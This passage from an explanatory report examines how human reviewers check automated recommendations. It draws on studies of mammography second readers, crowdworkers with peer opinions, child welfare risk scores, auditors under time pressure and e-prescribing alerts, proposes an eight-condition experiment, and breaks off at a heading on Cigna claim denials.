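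The second reader missed the cancer in 62% of readings where the first reader had missed it (32 of 52), compared with 4% of readings where the first reader had found it (13 of 316). If the misses had been unrelated, we would expect both readers to miss the cancer in about 6 readings instead of 32.

Part of this overlap must arise because faint tumours are hard for anyone to see. The rest may come from second readers trusting images the first reader left unmarked. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every second reader saw the first reader's marks. Comparing these readers with others who saw only the images would show how much the marks matter.

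Second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first reading when it came from the AI rather than a colleague. They may have been more sceptical of the AI, but its mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Most of the extra corrections were of false alarms, and the radiologists rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits.

When second readers were told whether a person or the AI had gone first, the share of cases in which they corrected an error rose from 13.6% to 19.1%. Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI went first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%), mainly because the AI had flagged more healthy breasts.

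A screening programme can add AI without letting it influence either radiologist's first reading. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The cases the AI scored as highest risk then went to a consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see its output. This meant the AI could flag a cancer that both had missed, but a low score could not make either of them search less carefully.

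It is still unclear how much a programme loses by showing AI marks to both radiologists while they read. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI left cancer detection almost unchanged, at 0.98 times the usual rate (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.05). Only two studies showed radiologists the AI's marks during their normal reading, and one of those came from a programme with a single reader. Across these two studies, detection was 1.31 times the usual rate, but the interval of 0.90 to 1.91 is compatible with a large gain or a small loss.

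## A colleague's opinion beside the system's

A reviewer can also ask a colleague for a second opinion without sharing the monitoring or the decision. For example, a doctor who doubts a system's diagnosis might ask another doctor to look at the scan, consider that opinion alongside the system's recommendation, and then decide alone.

### What a second opinion adds and what it costs

A colleague who judges the case independently provides new information. Suppose a system is right on 75% of yes-or-no cases, and so is a colleague who hasn't seen its recommendation. If their errors are unrelated, the recommendation is 90% likely to be right when the two agree, but only 50% likely when they disagree. The reviewer then knows to look more closely at the cases where they disagree.

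A dispute is not always a good reason to reject the recommendation, though. If the colleague is right on only 60% of cases, a disputed recommendation is still 67% likely to be right. When a system is very accurate, most disputes are the colleague's mistakes. For example, if the system is right on 980 of 1,000 cases and the colleague is right 90% of the time, the colleague will dispute 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 98 of the correct ones.

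A reviewer who suspects an error may hesitate to overrule the system alone, especially if managers track how often staff do so. A second opinion may give the reviewer the confidence to act. But consulting takes both people's time, and a mistaken colleague can persuade the reviewer to reject a correct recommendation.

### Film reviews with a stranger's opinion

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments in which they randomly assigned crowdworkers to receive a second opinion or not. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI model suggested an answer for each review and was right on 15 of the 20. The correct answers came from the critics' star ratings for the films.

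The first experiment had 428 participants. A control group saw only the AI's answer, while the other three groups also saw an answer from a peer, a crowdworker who had judged the same film reviews earlier without the AI. The researchers chose peers who agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time. The table compares each group with the control group. The accuracy figures are derived from the agreement rates the researchers report.

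| Peers' agreement with the AI | Peers' accuracy | AI's accuracy when the peer disagreed | Fall in over-reliance (d) | Rise in under-reliance (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 72% | 57% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 52% | 73% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 42% | 74% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The last two columns give Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual values vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. With the 77% peers, over-reliance was 12 percentage points lower than in the control group. If an accepted recommendation counts as 100 and a rejected one as 0, individual decisions had a standard deviation of about 46 points, so d is 12 ÷ 46, or 0.26. The largest fall in over-reliance was about 20 points on the same scale.

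Under-reliance rose by only six points with the 77% peers, but the AI gave three times as many correct recommendations as wrong ones. On average, each participant rejected about 0.6 more of the five wrong recommendations and 0.9 more of the 15 correct ones. This implies a small loss of accuracy, which was not statistically significant. So the experiment supports the hypothesis that people accept more wrong recommendations without a colleague's opinion, but not that they make worse decisions overall.

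Lu and colleagues point out that a second opinion's effect on accuracy may depend on how often the AI is right. If people always responded as they did to the 77% peers, a second opinion would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about five percentage points.

The peers were also poor advisers. Even the best group was slightly less accurate than the AI, and the 30% group did worse than guessing. When the 30% group disagreed with the AI, the AI was right about as often as usual, so their disagreement was almost no help in detecting its mistakes. Yet this group reduced over-reliance the most. Participants probably became more sceptical in general rather than better at spotting the AI's errors.

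The researchers' models of individual decisions show the same pattern. Without a second opinion, a typical participant followed 87% of correct recommendations and 79% of wrong ones. When one of the 77% peers disagreed with the AI, these figures fell to 67% and 55%. Even when such a peer agreed with a wrong recommendation, participants followed it 71% of the time, less often than the control group. Lu and colleagues suggest that people judged the AI by the overall level of agreement, without putting much effort into individual cases.

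Participants spent about five to eight seconds on each decision. The film reviews were 280 to 300 words long, which most people need more than a minute to read, so participants can't have read much of them. A reviewer who knows the file could treat a colleague's disagreement as a reason to reread it, but these participants mostly had two short answers to choose between. Lu and colleagues consider this realistic for people who label data with AI assistance, but not for high-stakes decisions.

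The peers were also strangers, and they gave no reasons. A reason would let the reviewer check whether a disagreement is based on something in the file. Lu and colleagues also propose showing the majority view of several peers. In their pilot study, crowdworkers working alone got 64% of the answers right. If three such people made unrelated errors, their majority would be right about 70% of the time, still below the AI's 75%.

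### The same opinion with a different label

The second experiment tested whether it matters who gives the opinion. Its 516 participants judged the same film reviews, and four of the five groups saw answers from the 77% or the 30% peers. The researchers told two of these groups that the answers came from another crowdworker, and the other two that they came from a second AI model.

The label made no significant difference to over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy. Under-reliance rose in all four groups, and over-reliance fell in three. Accuracy was significantly lower than in the control group for the group that saw the 77% peers' answers labelled as an AI's and the group that saw the 30% peers' answers labelled as a person's. These two groups differed in both label and peers, so it is hard to say why accuracy fell in them and not in the others.

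An organisation shouldn't conclude that a second AI can replace a colleague, because people wrote all of the answers. A real second model might have learned from the same data as the first, and so might make many of the same mistakes. Its agreement would then reassure the reviewer even when both models were wrong.

### Opinions on request

A reviewer who sees a second opinion on every case will see many correct recommendations disputed. In the third experiment, Lu and colleagues therefore gave two groups a button that revealed a peer's answer, and gave a control group no button. They hoped people would use it mainly when the AI was wrong.

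Most people never asked. Of the 336 participants, 31 in the group with the 77% peers (34% of that group) and 44 in the group with the 30% peers (39%) pressed the button at least once. Those who did asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right (51% against 47% of the time in the first group, and 43% against 37% in the second), but the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers randomly assigned the button, so comparing the whole groups fairly tests whether access to a colleague's opinion helps. Accuracy did not clearly change, over-reliance was not significantly lower, and under-reliance rose in both groups. However, the low take-up makes a benefit hard to detect. If asking reduced over-reliance by 14 points among a third of the group, the group's average would fall by only about five points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

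Lu and colleagues then looked only at the people who had asked for an opinion, who were not a random sample. They had less education and less programming knowledge than those who never asked, and they may have differed in other ways. Suppose half of every group is careful and accepts 40% of wrong recommendations, while the other half accepts 70%. The control group then accepts 55% on average. If only careful people ask for an opinion, those who ask accept 40%, so asking seems to reduce over-reliance by 15 percentage points even if the opinions have no effect.

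To limit this problem, the researchers paired each person who had asked with a member of the control group who was similar in age, education and other characteristics. With the 77% peers, those who asked accepted 47% of wrong recommendations, compared with 61% for their counterparts, and under-reliance did not clearly rise. Those who asked were also 73% accurate, compared with 69% for their counterparts, but this difference could be due to chance. With the 30% peers, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose, as in the earlier experiments.

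The result for the 77% peers is promising but weak. The researchers could not match people on unmeasured characteristics, such as carefulness. Oddly, under-reliance rose in this group as a whole but apparently not among the people who asked for a second opinion, which suggests that much of the rise came from people who never saw one. Perhaps the button itself made them suspect that the AI needed checking, or the groups differed by chance.

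### Child welfare teams

Colleagues can give reasons, and they often have information about a case that the system lacks. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, decided which of 207 reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate.

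The agency randomly assigned some of the teams to use a score from 1 to 20 that predicts a child's risk of being removed from home within two years. Workers on these teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed the case with their colleagues and reached an initial decision together before they looked up the score.

The caseworkers rarely deferred to the score. When it matched their decision, they noted this and moved on, and the researchers never saw them question it. They ignored mid-range scores because these did not point clearly towards investigating or not. One caseworker said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me."

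When a score contradicted the caseworkers' decision, they usually looked for reasons the score might be wrong. They argued that it gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular risk factors, such as alcohol, and that it lacked context. One team kept its decision not to investigate a suspected case of neglect despite a score of 19, because a caseworker thought the score left out details of how the parents were raising the child.

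Some of these objections were sound. The score did not use the details of the new report, so it could not reflect a recent injury or a parent's relapse. But the caseworkers raised these objections only when they disagreed with the score. If a team wrongly dismissed a report and the score was also low for the wrong reasons, nobody would have mentioned the same limitations.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker urged the others to reconsider because they could not rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led a caseworker to say they were uncomfortable dropping an allegation of sexual abuse. The team then alerted colleagues already handling another report about the child. In both cases, the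 score seems to have helped one member of the team voice a doubt.

The transcripts don't show whether the teams were right to reject the other scores, because the study did not follow what happened to the children. It also included no caseworkers who decided alone, so we can't tell how much of the scepticism came from having colleagues. The recordings date from soon after the county introduced the score, when staff had received three hours of training and some admitted that they had not read the material. Caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them. However, the trial by Grimon and Mills showed that child welfare teams can use such scores well.

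Discussion of this kind takes a lot of staff time. The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, so a team of five would spend a combined hour. Allegheny County (2024), which runs a similar screening tool in Pennsylvania, reports more than 80 intake decisions a day. Discussing each one this way would take the time of about ten full-time staff.

### Talking about scores in Allegheny County

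In Allegheny County, a call screener takes the report, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. To drop a case that scores 18 or more out of 20, the supervisor must use an override procedure. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors there.

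Officially, one screener and one supervisor handle each case, but the staff worked close together in an open office and often talked about surprising scores. One supervisor described holding brief discussions when the score was 19 but nothing in the allegations seemed to justify it. Staff also made a game of guessing scores before looking them up.

These conversations partly made up for a lack of training. The county deliberately told staff little about how the tool worked because it feared they would manipulate what they entered. Staff developed their own theories, many of which were broadly correct, but colleagues can also pass on mistakes or fail to correct ones they share. For example, many believed that a report with more people in it always scored higher, when more children actually lowered the score.

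Colleagues did not always encourage one another to reject a doubtful score, and may advise accepting it where staff feel pressure to follow the tool. Several employees believed that managers disapproved of frequent disagreement with the tool, and at times some followed it against their own judgement. One described helping screeners think through cases with high scores but minor allegations, while keeping in mind that an analytics team was watching and might accuse them of not using the tool.

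Staff told the researchers that they had fewer critical discussions about the tool than before. When they gave feedback on scores that seemed wrong, they felt that managers mostly explained why the scores were right. They also thought they disagreed with the tool less than they once had. Kawakami and colleagues recommend that agencies support open, critical discussion among staff and give them enough information about the tool to keep false theories from spreading.

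Staff accounts of their own independence may be unreliable. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched this person switch from dropping a case to investigating it after seeing a high score, although the score was not high enough to require an investigation. With 13 interviews in a single office, the study can't show how common this is, but the example is a reason to be cautious when colleagues say they reached their opinion without the system's help.

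### What graders wanted from their peers

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked people what would help them oversee a system. They held four workshops, each with three people who had graded work in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. They then discussed what they needed and designed an interface on paper.

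Participants often wanted to talk with other graders about unusual answers, and some added student identifiers to their designs so that they could discuss particular answers later. One group designed a "Board of Shame", where graders could share strange or funny answers. The group said this would motivate them to look out for such answers.

The graders mostly wanted company and a way to compare notes, rather than a second opinion on each recommendation. This might keep them attentive during dull work. A shared collection of odd answers could also teach them where the AI tends to go wrong, but Faas and colleagues did not test whether any of the designs helped people find more errors.

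Some participants wanted the AI itself to act as a colleague, for example as a chatbot they could question or a penguin that danced when a student gave a good answer. Faas and colleagues warn that this could make people biased towards the AI or too reliant on it. A chatbot that justifies its own marks also adds no independent judgement, so it can't replace a second opinion.

### Whether a colleague who has seen the recommendation is still independent

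In Allegheny County, the supervisor sees the score and the call screener's recommendation together. The screener has seen the score too. If both point towards an investigation, the supervisor may think two independent sources agree, even though the screener may have simply followed the tool.

In the example from the start of this section, the system and the colleague are each right on 75% of cases when they judge separately. Suppose instead that the colleague sees the recommendation first, adopts it without further thought in 60% of cases and judges independently in the rest.

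| | Colleague judges separately | Colleague sees the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the recommendation is right if the colleague agrees | 90% | 79% |
| Chance that it is right if the colleague disagrees | 50% | 50% |
| Share of wrong recommendations that the colleague disputes | 75% | 30% |

The colleague's agreement is now much weaker evidence, raising the chance that the recommendation is right from 75% to only 79%. A reviewer who doesn't know that the colleague copied the recommendation would be far too confident in it. Disagreement is as informative as before, because a colleague who disputes the recommendation must have formed their own view. But it happens less often, so it alerts the reviewer to only 30% of the system's errors instead of 75%.

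Real colleagues may not follow this pattern exactly. Some might look harder for mistakes once they know what the system recommends, as the Douglas County teams did when they disagreed with a score. But the second readers in the breast screening experiment missed most of the cancers the first reader had missed, as we would expect if many of them trusted the earlier reading.

Organisations can keep a colleague's opinion independent by withholding the system's recommendation. According to Allegheny County, the investigators and caseworkers who take over after screening never see the score, so it does not affect whether they open a case or remove a child. But they know that someone decided to investigate, and the score may have influenced that decision. They also gather new evidence, which makes their judgement more useful than a second reading of the same file.

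Withholding the score from caseworkers also causes problems. A supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that caseworkers sometimes complained about having to investigate cases that looked harmless. The supervisor had approved some of these investigations because of a high score, and found the decision hard to explain to caseworkers who could not see the score. If they had known the score, they could have told the supervisor where it was wrong, but they would have started the investigation knowing what the tool predicted.

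Hiding the recommendation doesn't make two colleagues fully independent, because they may have had the same training or be relying on the same incomplete file. The Douglas County teams made their first decision without the score, but their members heard one another's views before deciding. A team of five that agrees after a discussion therefore gives weaker evidence than five people who reached the same conclusion separately. Asking each person to write down a judgement before the discussion would preserve more of that evidence and add little to the 12 minutes the teams already spent on each report.

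## Studies that vary more than one factor

A reviewer may have a hard case, a short deadline and no colleague to ask. Most of the experiments described so far changed one of these conditions at a time, so they can't show what happens when the conditions combine.

### How one factor can change the effect of another

Suppose an insurer measures the share of wrong recommendations that its assessors accept, for simple and complicated claims, with and without a deadline. The figures are invented.

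| | Enough time | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 20% | 25% |
| Complicated claims | 30% | 60% |

The deadline raises acceptance of wrong recommendations by five percentage points on simple claims and 30 on complicated ones. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Without it, the deadline would add five points on both kinds of claim, and hurried assessors would accept 35% of wrong recommendations on complicated claims instead of 60%.

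Two separate experiments would miss this. One that used only simple claims would show that a deadline adds five points, and one that gave everyone enough time would show that complexity adds ten. Adding both effects to the 20% starting point gives 35%. An experiment that makes cases harder and shortens the deadline together, as the aircraft experiment did, would show a 40-point difference but not how much each factor contributed. Combining results from different studies is even riskier, because the studies also differ in their tasks, participants and systems.

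The checking rule described earlier gives a reason to expect the factors to interact. In the insurance example, checking was still worthwhile when it cost more or found fewer errors, but not when both happened at once. One factor can also limit the effect of another. If assessors already accept 90% of wrong recommendations on complicated claims, a deadline can raise that rate by at most ten percentage points.

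### Deadlines and difficulty

In the drone experiment by Rice and colleagues, people with less time depended more on the system, which improved their performance when the system was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) varied time pressure and how hard the target was to find. Time pressure was less beneficial for easy targets than for difficult ones, and the researchers suggest that it helps only with difficult ones.

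This makes sense if people need little help with easy targets. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and a hurried person working alone is right on about 90% of easy targets and 60% of hard ones. Following the system would then raise the person's accuracy by about 5 percentage points on easy targets and 35 on hard ones. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* had people categorise shapes with reliable, unreliable or no automated help. It found that the automation influenced them more on difficult tasks, and warns that unreliable automation can become a hindrance on such tasks.

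*The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk* tested reliance more directly, with 235 auditors from two large accounting firms in the United States. The auditors read about a company and recommended how much to adjust its allowance for unpaid customer bills. They then saw a figure from a decision aid that the researchers described as right eight times out of ten, and could revise their recommendation. Some had a tight time limit and others a generous one. The complex version of the case gave the same financial information as the simple one, but in prose instead of tables.

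With a generous limit, the average weight of advice was 0.22 for tables and 0.38 for prose. With a tight limit, the averages were 0.63 and 0.81. The tight limit added about 0.4 in both versions, so time pressure and complexity both increased reliance but did not interact.

The researchers also varied the auditors' risk of being sued over a mistake. A higher risk raised the average weight they gave the aid from 0.37 to 0.66, whereas a larger bonus made people in the maze experiments accept fewer wrong answers. One explanation is that auditors can defend themselves in court by showing that they followed the aid. Higher stakes may encourage reviewers to check a system's recommendations when they would be penalized for any mistake, but not when they would be penalized mainly for mistakes made after overruling the system.

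When auditors faced a tight time limit, complexity raised the weight from 0.47 to 0.69 if the legal risk was low, but only from 0.81 to 0.92 if it was high. The researchers conclude that each additional pressure has less effect, but the second increase may also have been smaller because the measure could not go above 1.

These results need replication. The time limit shifted reliance by nearly four standard deviations, when 0.8 counts as a large effect. The paper also gives different standard deviations for the same groups in its text and tables. It doesn't report whether the auditors' final figures were right, so the extra reliance may have been sensible.

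Reliance on recommendations and the quality of the work may also respond differently to time pressure and complexity. In *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness*, a field experiment with 63 public accountants, the two factors did interact, and their interaction made the audits less effective.

### Complicated prescriptions and wrong alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* varied case complexity and the quality of a system's alerts. In the study, 120 medical students in Australia, in the last two years of their degree, prescribed medicines for hypothetical patients. Simple cases contained six pieces of information, including three medicines to prescribe, and complex cases contained 17, including eight medicines.

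One medicine in each case was unsafe for that patient. The software either warned about it, gave no alerts, or missed it and raised a false alarm about a safe medicine. Students knew that alerts could be wrong, and they could look up any medicine in a built-in drug reference. The table shows the share of students who made each error.

| Error and alerts | Simple cases | Complex cases |
|---|---|---|
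| Missed the unsafe medicine, no alerts | 46% | 48% |
| Missed the unsafe medicine, correct alert | 8% | 9% |
| Missed the unsafe medicine, system failed to warn | 79% | 75% |
| Left out a safe medicine, no alerts | 3% | 13% |
| Left out a safe medicine, false alarm | 69% | 64% |

The system's failures caused many errors, but complexity did not significantly change their number. Based on a rough calculation from the reported statistics, complexity is unlikely to have raised the 79% figure by more than about seven points. Interrupting students with a dose calculation had no clear effect either.

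Complexity did change how students checked. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), which analysed their use of the drug reference in the same experiment, found that they were about as likely to open the relevant medicine's entry in complex cases as in simple ones. But among cases where they opened any entry, the share of time they spent reading the reference was 19.5% in complex cases, compared with 33.6% in simple ones.

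Complex cases took a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 45 seconds for simple ones. Together, the times and percentages imply about 55 seconds of reading for three medicines in a simple case (roughly 18 seconds each) and 63 seconds for eight in a complex one (roughly 8 seconds each). These estimates are approximate because the two sets of figures come from slightly different sets of cases.

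Less reading per medicine did not lead to more errors, possibly because opening the right entry often didn't help. Of the students who looked up the medicine behind a false alarm, 46% still left that medicine out, although the reference contradicted the alert.

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera also used the experiment to test whether mental overload causes automation bias. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, students found the complex cases more demanding, but those who missed unsafe medicines had a lower cognitive load than those who caught them. This is evidence against overload as the cause of the missed errors. The students who missed them may have felt less burdened because they checked less. The researchers did not vary the time available, so complexity might still matter when reviewers can't spend twice as long on a complex case.

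### Pairs planning a trip

In *When in Doubt!* (2024), Salimzadeh and Gadiraju put 256 people into pairs and asked them to choose the best of ten routes for a trip, considering time and cost. Each pair did three tasks. Simple tasks had four constraints, such as fares and travel times, and complex ones had eight. Participants received exact values in the low-uncertainty version, and ranges or probabilities for things like traffic and weather in the high-uncertainty version.

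The two participants in each pair first chose a route alone, then shared their choices in a chat. An AI model recommended a route, and the pair discussed it until they agreed. The AI was wrong on one of the three tasks. There was no time limit.

The researchers report how often pairs agreed with the AI, but not separately for right and wrong recommendations. If agreement refers to the pair's final choice, the other figures limit what those two rates can be. With low uncertainty, pairs were right on 91% of tasks but agreed with the AI on only 65%, so the tasks on which they corrected the AI must outnumber those on which they followed its mistakes by 26 in every 100. The AI was wrong on only 33 in every 100, so pairs can have followed its mistakes on at most about four, or 11% of its wrong recommendations. The last two columns of the table apply the same reasoning to each condition.

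| Condition | Pairs' accuracy | Agreement with AI | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 79% | 56% | at most 16% | 16–24% |
| High complexity | 62% | 51% | at most 34% | 24–40% |
| Low uncertainty | 91% | 65% | at most 11% | 3–8% |
| High uncertainty | 51% | 43% | at most 38% | 36–55% |

Under high uncertainty, pairs rejected at least a third of the AI's correct recommendations. They would have done better by always following the AI, which was right on 67% of tasks. Over-reliance may have risen too, but it isn't possible to tell from these figures.

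This differs from the crowd-counting and aircraft experiments, where people followed advice more when the task was harder. One possible reason is that both members of a pair had committed to a route and discussed it before they saw the recommendation. But no one in this experiment worked alone, so we can't tell whether having a partner made people more sceptical of the AI.

Pairs' final choices were also more accurate than individuals' first choices, by seven points on complex tasks and three on simple ones. Some of this gain may have come from talking to a partner rather than from the AI. Uncertainty lengthened the discussion after the recommendation from 91 seconds to 108. The researchers report that pairs were more efficient on complex tasks, but this is hard to reconcile with their averages, which show lower accuracy and almost the same decision time.

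Salimzadeh and Gadiraju combined both levels of complexity with both levels of uncertainty in their experiment, but analysed the two factors separately. Their results therefore don't show whether uncertainty is more damaging when a task is also complex.

### Time, colleagues and complexity together

No published experiment seems to have varied time pressure, access to a colleague and case complexity together while people reviewed automated recommendations, although there may be one that uses different terms. Van Rossum's experiment varied time pressure and compared human with AI advisers, but each participant had only one type of adviser, and complexity stayed the same.

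Santos and Cunha (2021), in *Influence of Trust, Time Pressure and Complexity Factors in Judgment and Decision-Making*, studied similar factors, but without an automated system. They gave 126 Brazilian auditors a case in which two auditors disagreed about writing off money that customers owed. Participants rated their support for an accounting adjustment from −5 (definitely against) to +5 (definitely in favour). The researchers varied how far participants could trust a colleague who advised making the adjustment, whether there was a deadline, and how much information the case contained and how clear it was. The table shows average support, calculated from the researchers' regression coefficients.

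| Colleague and case | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| High trust, simple case | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| High trust, complex case | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Low trust, simple case | 3.1 | −2.0 |
| Low trust, complex case | −2.2 | −3.0 |

When trust was low, a deadline reduced support for the adjustment by about five points on the simple case but by less than one on the complex case, where auditors already opposed it. When trust was high, neither the deadline nor complexity made much difference. If the study had used only trusted colleagues, researchers might have concluded that deadlines don't matter.

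Santos and Cunha see trusted advice as a way to reduce the effects of pressure and complexity. But the case had no known right answer, so steady support for the adjustment doesn't show that the auditors decided well. They may have accepted a trusted colleague's advice without checking it, which would be as risky as accepting a trusted system's advice unchecked. Every participant also received a colleague's advice, so the experiment can't show what happens when no colleague is available. Each group had only about 16 auditors, so the group averages are imprecise.

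### An experiment with eight conditions

To fill the gap, an experiment would need to test every combination of time pressure (enough time or a deadline), colleagues (one or none) and case complexity (simple or complex), which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions.

Each participant might review 40 recommendations, of which eight are wrong. The case file should contain enough evidence to reveal every error, so that accepting a wrong recommendation is a failure to check rather than bad luck. The system should be equally accurate on simple and complex cases. Otherwise, relying on it more in complex cases might be a mistake only because the system is less accurate on them.

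The deadline should be a fixed fraction, such as half, of the time people normally take, measured separately for simple and complex cases. A single limit would put more pressure on people with complex cases. The colleague should judge the case without seeing the recommendation, and the clock should keep running during the consultation because consulting a colleague also takes time at work. Researchers should compare everyone who could consult a colleague with everyone who couldn't, since people who choose to do so may be more careful anyway.

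All groups should also see the same kind of explanation. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), some combinations of pressure and explanation improved how people used an AI's advice, while others made it worse.

The experiment needs to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) records these for each decision, as "detrimental adherence" and "detrimental override". If a colleague reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance just as much, reviewers might simply have become more sceptical of the system. A separate group should judge the same cases without the system, to show which errors people would have made anyway.

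Such an experiment would need many participants. Suppose individual over-reliance rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and each person takes part in one condition. Researchers would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that a deadline raises over-reliance by ten points on average. They would need about 780 to detect that the deadline's effect is ten points larger on complex cases than on simple ones, and about 3,100 to detect that having a colleague changes this difference by ten points.

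Giving each participant both simple and complex cases would reduce these numbers, because each person would serve as their own comparison. This approach suits time pressure less well, because participants in the first alien experiment kept working quickly after the timer was gone.

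## Reviewers at work in public services, insurance and the military

Researchers running an experiment can plant wrong recommendations and count how many people accept them, but in a real office usually nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. Few organisations publish how long their reviewers spend on each case. Most of what we know about reviewers at work therefore comes from software faults, leaked documents, lawsuits and accident investigations. This evidence has many gaps, but it concerns people whose decisions had real consequences.

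### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's child welfare hotline introduced its risk score in August 2016. Some scores were later found to have been miscalculated, partly because database queries had returned zeros by mistake. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those call screeners had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports of abuse or neglect from before and after the tool's introduction.

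Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, but only about 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the score, reports with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not that score was correct. The visits to families suggest that the screeners chose well, because the agency went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases with a score that was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

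The highest-risk reports carried a "mandatory" label, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Screeners still investigated only 66% of all labelled reports, and 57% of those wrongly labelled because of the fault.

The 57% is not an over-reliance rate, because an investigation can be justified even when the score is wrong. A child whose score should have been 16 instead of 18 may still need a visit. Screeners might also have investigated many of these reports without the label. Before the tool, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have correctly received it. Wrongly labelled reports presumably involved less risk, yet screeners investigated them about as often, so the label may have prompted some unnecessary investigations. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not measure this effect because they had no way to reproduce the faulty scores for the earlier period.

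Screeners were better at spotting scores that were too low than too high. They investigated reports that deserved the label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. They showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high, except in the highest band. Perhaps they looked harder for reasons to investigate because they most feared dropping a report about a child who was later hurt.

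The study does not report how long each decision took. Screeners had heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which contained hundreds of items and were often correct where the score was not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The researchers think the extra information and the earlier experience both helped, but they couldn't test either. Staff who have only ever worked with the score may be worse at noticing its errors. Kawakami and colleagues later interviewed staff in the same office, who felt pressure to follow the tool.

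### Experiments with Dutch civil servants

Three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, found no automation bias. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The first group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the second.

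This is good evidence that people don't defer to a recommendation just because a machine made it. It is weaker evidence that they check recommendations, because someone who believed every adviser would also treat the algorithm and the expert alike.

In one of the experiments, participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it made no clear difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. A reviewer can therefore reject many recommendations without checking any of them, by accepting only those that fit a stereotype.

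### Fifteen minutes for each report

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies child welfare teams in a large county in the western United States. A supervisor and up to three caseworkers meet for an hour to discuss up to four reports, which gives them about 15 minutes for each. They read the caller's account, the family's history with the agency and any criminal records.

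In December 2021, the county added a score that, like Douglas County's, predicts removal from home within two years. For technical reasons, supervisors could display it in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The researchers estimated the score's effect using this difference and records of when supervisors consulted it.

The effect was small. In the model with the most statistical controls, using the score made teams about nine percentage points less likely to investigate low-risk reports, though this estimate is imprecise. There was no clear change in how often they investigated high-risk reports. The effects also faded over time, even though supervisors seemed to consult the score more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that teams had either learned what they could from the score or learned to disregard it.

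The design has serious weaknesses. Morning and afternoon teams received somewhat different reports, such as from different kinds of callers. Because timestamps were unreliable, the researchers also couldn't separate morning from afternoon meetings in the period before the score was introduced, so they can't rule out that morning teams had always decided differently. The raw figures also show the opposite pattern, with teams investigating 46% of reports when they used the score and 39% when they did not.

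Haim and Vaithianathan worry more that staff will rely on the score too little than too much. The score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did, and they suggest that agencies might encourage staff to rely on it more. But this comparison favours the score because it was built to predict removals. Teams have to judge whether a child is in imminent danger, and they use details of the new report that the score does not include.

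On busy days, the county's supervisor decides alone on any reports that the team did not reach within the hour. Time pressure thus also leaves the reviewer without colleagues, so a busy day may weaken oversight in two ways. The study does not compare these solo decisions with those of the teams, and the practice deserves separate research.

These studies make it hard to claim that reviewers generally defer to automated recommendations. The child welfare staff changed some decisions after seeing a score but ignored it in many others. However, they worked in conditions that favour checking, such as having information the system lacked and a supervisor or team to consult. They were also making forecasts, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found excessive distrust of algorithms in forecasts of human behaviour and automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where people can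 in principle find out the truth. The results may not apply to reviewers who decide in seconds without opening a file.

### Claim denials at Cigna

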